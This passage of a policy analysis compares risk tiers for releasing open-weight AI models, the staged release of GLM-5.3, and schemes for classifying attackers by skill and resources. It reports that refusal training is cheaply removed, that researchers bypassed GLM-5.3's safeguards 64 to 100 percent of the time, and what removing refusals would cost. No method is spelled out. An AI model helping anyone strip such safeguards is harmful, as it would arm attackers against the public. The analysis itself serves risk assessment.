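| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including the risk from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with basic safety practices, documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages, for example to vetted researchers or through an online service |
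| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular kind of harm | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

The green zone directly accounts for redistribution. If an altered version of a model would be too dangerous, the developer can't put the model there just because the official version refuses harmful requests.

The yellow zone is more difficult. A developer can restrict a model while hosting it, but those restrictions end when it releases the weights. A staged release that ends in full publication is therefore safe only if the model would qualify for the green zone by the last stage. Training the model to refuse more requests is unlikely to achieve this, because attackers can undo such training cheaply. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data would be harder to undo, but by this stage it would mean training the model again. Delaying full publication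 could still help if testing showed that the model was less dangerous than feared, or if defenders used the time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its release, Tse and colleagues look to others, especially hosting platforms, to limit the damage. 10a Labs' findings suggest that acting against the few accounts that compress models would affect more copies than acting against the many people who alter them. But one of the three largest compressing accounts has already disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that copies of its models persist elsewhere.

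### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, so Z.AI is partly describing its own conduct. The framework doesn't assign the model to a zone, but the release closely resembled the procedure for the yellow zone.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The model had become better at hacking than the company intended. It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4 percent. Z.AI tested and strengthened the safeguards while its security partners examined the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that customers could also use the model through subscriptions and Z.AI's online service before the weights came out.

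Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, 14 days after announcing the model. The delay was longer than the 11 days for Kimi K3 but shorter than the 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019 and the release of its largest version. Z.AI acknowledged at the announcement that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out first, on August 27, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). It has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as the full model, so more people can afford to run it. In Anthropic's tests, it still turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack. Vonk reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. An assessor who considered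 only the full model could therefore underestimate how many people the release would reach.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass the extra safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that Anthropic competes with Z.AI and profits from keeping its own weights closed, but also that both companies' accounts could be true, because Z.AI may have spent two weeks adding protections that anyone with the weights could remove.

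The delay may have done more for defenders. Security partners had the model for two weeks before attackers could download it, although that is little time to find flaws, fix them and persuade users to install the fixes. Z.AI said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, but it announced this on the first day of the delay, so the figure doesn't measure what the delay achieved.

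By October 6, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered this a reason to doubt calls for a ban on open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate, visible disaster. But an attacker who runs a model privately leaves the developer no record of its use, and victims may never learn which model helped write the code used against them.

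## Where the schemes place the same attackers

Assessors of open-weight models can now choose among three schemes for describing attackers. RAND grades a whole operation on five levels, Zhang rates six resources separately, and Tse and colleagues sort people by what they can do to a model. This section compares the schemes by applying each to the same four hypothetical attackers.

The hobbyist has $800, two weeks and a home computer, and can run a model by following instructions. The machine-learning expert has $500 and a free weekend. Neither knows much about biology or hacking. The criminal group is ten experienced hackers with $1 million, six months and their own servers, but none of them has ever trained a model. The state program has one year, $10 million, government facilities, its own data and a staff of 100, including scientists and machine-learning engineers.

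The table also includes the attacker that OpenAI simulated in 2025. The letters in the third column stand for technical skill with AI (S), knowledge of the harmful field (P), organization (C), infrastructure (I), funding (F) and time (T). Higher numbers mean more of each.

| Attacker | RAND's levels | Zhang's scales | Types in Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | OC1 | S2, P1–P2, C1, I1, F1, T3 | Ordinary user, or skilled developer if a ready-made tool counts |
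| Machine-learning expert | OC1 by money and time, but not by skill | S4, P1–P2, C1, I1, F1, T2 | Skilled developer |
| Criminal group | OC3 | S3, P4 (for hacking), C2–C3, I3, F3–F4, T4–T5 | Between types |
| State program | OC4 | S4, P4–P5, C4–C5, I4, F4–F5, T5 | Well-resourced actor |
| OpenAI's simulated attacker | Between OC3 and OC4 | S4, I3 or higher, F4, with the rest unclear | Well-resourced actor, or slightly below |

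### The hobbyist and the expert

The hobbyist's money and skill fit OC1 on RAND's scale. The hobbyist's two weeks are longer than the several days OC1 allows and closer to OC2, but RAND tells readers to choose the best overall fit, which is still OC1.

Tse and colleagues would call the hobbyist an ordinary user, because ordinary users don't change a model's weights. But a hobbyist with a ready-made tool for removing refusals could count as a skilled developer, and as S4 on Zhang's scale. A hobbyist who wants to fine-tune a model instead may not need to write the training examples. 10a Labs found 178 malicious datasets among the Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards.

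The expert has less money and time than the hobbyist, so the expert is at OC1 on both measures. Skill is harder to place because RAND's definitions don't cover machine learning. If an assessor substitutes machine learning for information security, the expert matches the experienced professionals of OC3. RAND's best-fit rule probably still puts the expert at OC1 overall, with the hobbyist.

That would be a serious mistake in a test of an open-weight model. This expert could carry out the attack on Kimi K2.5 within the weekend and the budget. Without a ready-made tool, the hobbyist might spend the whole two weeks learning how to start. On Zhang's scales, the expert is two levels higher than the hobbyist on technical skill and one level lower on time.

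The types used by Tse and colleagues also separate the two, but they don't show how little money and time the expert has. Anthropic estimates that removing most of GLM-5.3's refusals would cost an experienced team $1,200 and take about three days on one machine. That exceeds the expert's budget and would take longer than a weekend. Someone with the same skill and a week's vacation might manage it, but both people would be classed as skilled developers.

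### The criminal group and the state program

The criminal group matches RAND's definition of OC3 almost exactly. It is harder to place on Zhang's scales, because its $1 million budget falls on the boundary between F3 and F4, and its six months on the boundary between T4 and T5. Its ten people belong at C2 by number, but at C3 if they have defined roles.

The two schemes differ because RAND gives maximums, while Zhang gives ranges that share an endpoint. An assessor who put the group at F4 and gave the simulated attacker the maximum F4 budget would spend $10 million, ten times what the group has. The assessor could avoid this by using the group's actual budget.

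The group is hardest to place among the four types. Its members can build software that lets a model carry out long hacking tasks, which Tse and colleagues list among the abilities of professional teams. But they can't fine-tune a model, which even a skilled developer can do. The types assume that several abilities rise together, even though they seem to measure only the ability to work with a model. The group could fix its weakness by hiring an expert for a weekend, so an assessor would be wise to treat it as a professional team if such experts are for hire.

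RAND's higher placement is reasonable if the group uses a model to break into networks, because the group's hacking skill matters there. It is less reasonable if the question is whether the group could alter the model.

All three schemes put the state program at or near the top. RAND has a level above it, for attackers with ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget. Zhang's top funding level starts at $10 million and has no upper limit, so this program and one with $1 billion could both be F5. Tse and colleagues would also put both in the same type, since they have none above well-resourced actors. RAND's levels are therefore better for distinguishing an ordinary state project from a national priority.

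The schemes also differ in how they treat an attacker's own data. Tse and colleagues include proprietary data in their definition of a well-resourced actor. Zhang has no separate scale for data, but mentions freely downloadable datasets at the lowest infrastructure level and proprietary code at the next. RAND's definitions leave out data. A state with decades of unpublished laboratory results would get the same RAND level as one with none, even though the first might be able to teach a model something no other attacker could.

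### Where OpenAI's attacker belongs

OpenAI's simulated attacker has a seven-figure computing budget, which generally exceeds the OC3 maximum. But an OC4 operation also has state resources, such as the ability to intercept communications, and Wallace and colleagues gave their attacker none of these.

State resources matter much less for fine-tuning than for theft, because an attacker can train a released model on their own machines without intercepting a company's messages. OC4 is therefore a reasonable label for OpenAI's attacker when assessing only how well they could alter a released model, but it would be misleading when assessing whether they could then carry out a major espionage operation.

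OpenAI's attacker may fall slightly short of the well-resourced actor among the four types, because OpenAI's attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Tse and colleagues ask developers to measure only what a well-resourced actor could get from a model through fine-tuning.

### Many weak attackers or one strong one

A higher level means that an attacker is more capable, but attackers at lower levels could create more risk if there are far more of them.

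Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of success and there are *n* independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 500 hobbyists each make one attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 percent. Even 161 such hobbyists would be more likely to produce a success than a state program that makes one attempt with an 80 percent chance. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either chance for a catastrophic attack.

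The number of attempts is just as uncertain, but 500 is not obviously too high. The uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had about 179 million downloads in total, so one serious attempt for every 360,000 downloads would produce about 500. But many of those downloads must be repeats or automated, and most people who download such a model have no plan to hurt anyone.

The formula also counts every success equally. On average, the 500 hobbyists would succeed five times and the state 0.8 times. The hobbyists would do more expected damage unless a successful state attack did more than 6.25 times as much damage as a successful hobbyist attack. It easily would if the state cut off a city's electricity and the hobbyists committed invoice fraud. If both are trying to release the same pathogen, the expected number of successes matters more.

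In the cyberattack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modeled, AI was estimated to increase the total number of attacks most in amateur phishing at OC1 and data theft at OC2. This fits the idea that AI can add risk through large numbers of weaker attackers, though the estimates came from simulated experts and the scenarios involved different crimes.

### When the attempts aren't independent

The 99.3 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that each hobbyist succeeds or fails independently of the others. This is doubtful if they all use the same model. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the model lacks a crucial piece of knowledge, in which case everyone fails. If the model has it, each hobbyist has a 10 percent chance of success. Each hobbyist's overall chance is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 10 percent.

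| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---:|---:|
| One by a state, *p* = 80% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 500 by hobbyists, *p* = 0.1%, independent | 39% | 0.5 |
| 500 by hobbyists, *p* = 1%, independent | 99.3% | 5 |
| 500 by hobbyists, *p* = 1%, all relying on the same uncertain knowledge | 10% | 5 |

The last two rows both average five successes. If the attempts depend on one another, the likely outcomes are either no successes or a great many. In this example, the model would help either no one or about 50 people succeed, and 50 successful attacks might be harder for a society to withstand than five separate ones.

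OpenAI's tests give some reason to expect shared failures. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer. This did not improve scores on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, though it might have if each copy had made different mistakes. Five hundred people who ask the same model for help could get the same wrong answer, although a few might know enough to notice it.

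The first attack can also change later attackers' chances of success. Police may look for similar plans and companies may fix the weakness, which would lower those chances, but publicity could raise them by giving others a method to copy. Murray and colleagues account for dependence between the steps of a single attack by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did, but their method does not cover one attacker learning from another.

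Redistribution can raise *p* for all the hobbyists at once. Suppose the model refuses the most important requests as the developer released it, so each hobbyist has a 0.1 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is then about 39 percent. If a capable modifier publishes a version that doesn't refuse, and this raises each hobbyist's chance to 1 percent, the chance of at least one success rises to 99.3 percent. None of the hobbyists has gained any money, time or skill, so their RAND level and all six of their ratings on Zhang's scales stay the same.

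The effect may be larger for bigger models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards is wider for larger models. But few hobbyists could run the largest models themselves.

Redistribution also makes the attempts less independent, because everyone who downloads the popular version gets the same flaws. An assessor who used the higher *p* but still assumed independence would probably overstate the chance of at least one success.

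### The case for a single scale

Officials and companies can write a single scale into a rule. A standard such as "safe against every attacker up to OC3" is easy to remember and to compare across models. Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, measures the threat of theft against "RAND OC3 groups", a term that readers can look up. The policy calls the people a model would help most "low to medium resourced actors", a phrase whose meaning readers have to guess.

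A single scale also lets analysts match attackers with defenses, as RAND's security levels do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company could choose level 4 for its model weights and level 2 for its research insights. They also compared experts' ratings of the attackers and defenses at each level, and adjusted defenses that were too weak or too strong. Such a comparison would be very difficult with 12,500 possible attacker profiles.

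Having few levels also makes it harder for a developer to pick an attacker against which its model looks safe. A developer that can choose any combination of six ratings might find such an attacker, but with five fixed levels, outsiders would quickly notice if it tested only the lowest.

Defenders of a single scale can also reply that, although real attackers are uneven, an assessor can place each one at the highest level that any of their resources reaches. The expert with $500 would then be at OC3 because of skill, and a test with OC3's full $1 million would easily cover them. This rule is safe but can be very wasteful. If the model failed the test, the developer wouldn't know whether the danger came from a skilled person with a free weekend or only from a group with $1 million. The first would be far more alarming, because there are many more such people.

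### The case for several scales

An assessor can answer that question with separate scales, which Zhang designed so that assessors could vary one resource at a time. One test could keep the budget below $1,000 and compare someone who can only run a model with someone who can alter its weights. A second could keep skill the same and raise the budget. The results would suggest whether skill or money limits attackers. If skill is the limit, an easy new tool could suddenly make the model much more dangerous, whereas falling hardware prices would matter more if the limit is money.

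Slight differences in test participants' expertise and resources can also have large, unexpected effects on performance, according to RAND's 2026 work on testing AI agents in biology, which Zhang cites. Two laboratories could both claim to have simulated an OC1 attacker, one with a beginner and the other with a machine-learning engineer, and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The public registry that Zhang proposes could show that developers had tested many novices with small budgets but no biologists with small budgets. A list of RAND levels would not reveal that gap, because both groups would probably appear under OC1.

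The drawback is that a regulator still has to combine the six ratings into a decision. That requires choosing how to weigh skill against money, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology. More ratings also give assessors more chances to disagree, as with the criminal group's three borderline ratings.

The case for several scales is stronger for designing tests of open-weight models. A single scale is least reliable for people with great skill and little money, and a public release gives those people access to the model's weights. A single level is more practical for setting a policy threshold, provided that the policy states how to place attackers who rank high on one scale and low on another.

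Assessors who record an attacker's money, time, staff, skills and data can work out a RAND level later, using whichever rule a regulator prefers. They can't recover those details from the level alone, because "OC1" could mean either the hobbyist or the expert.
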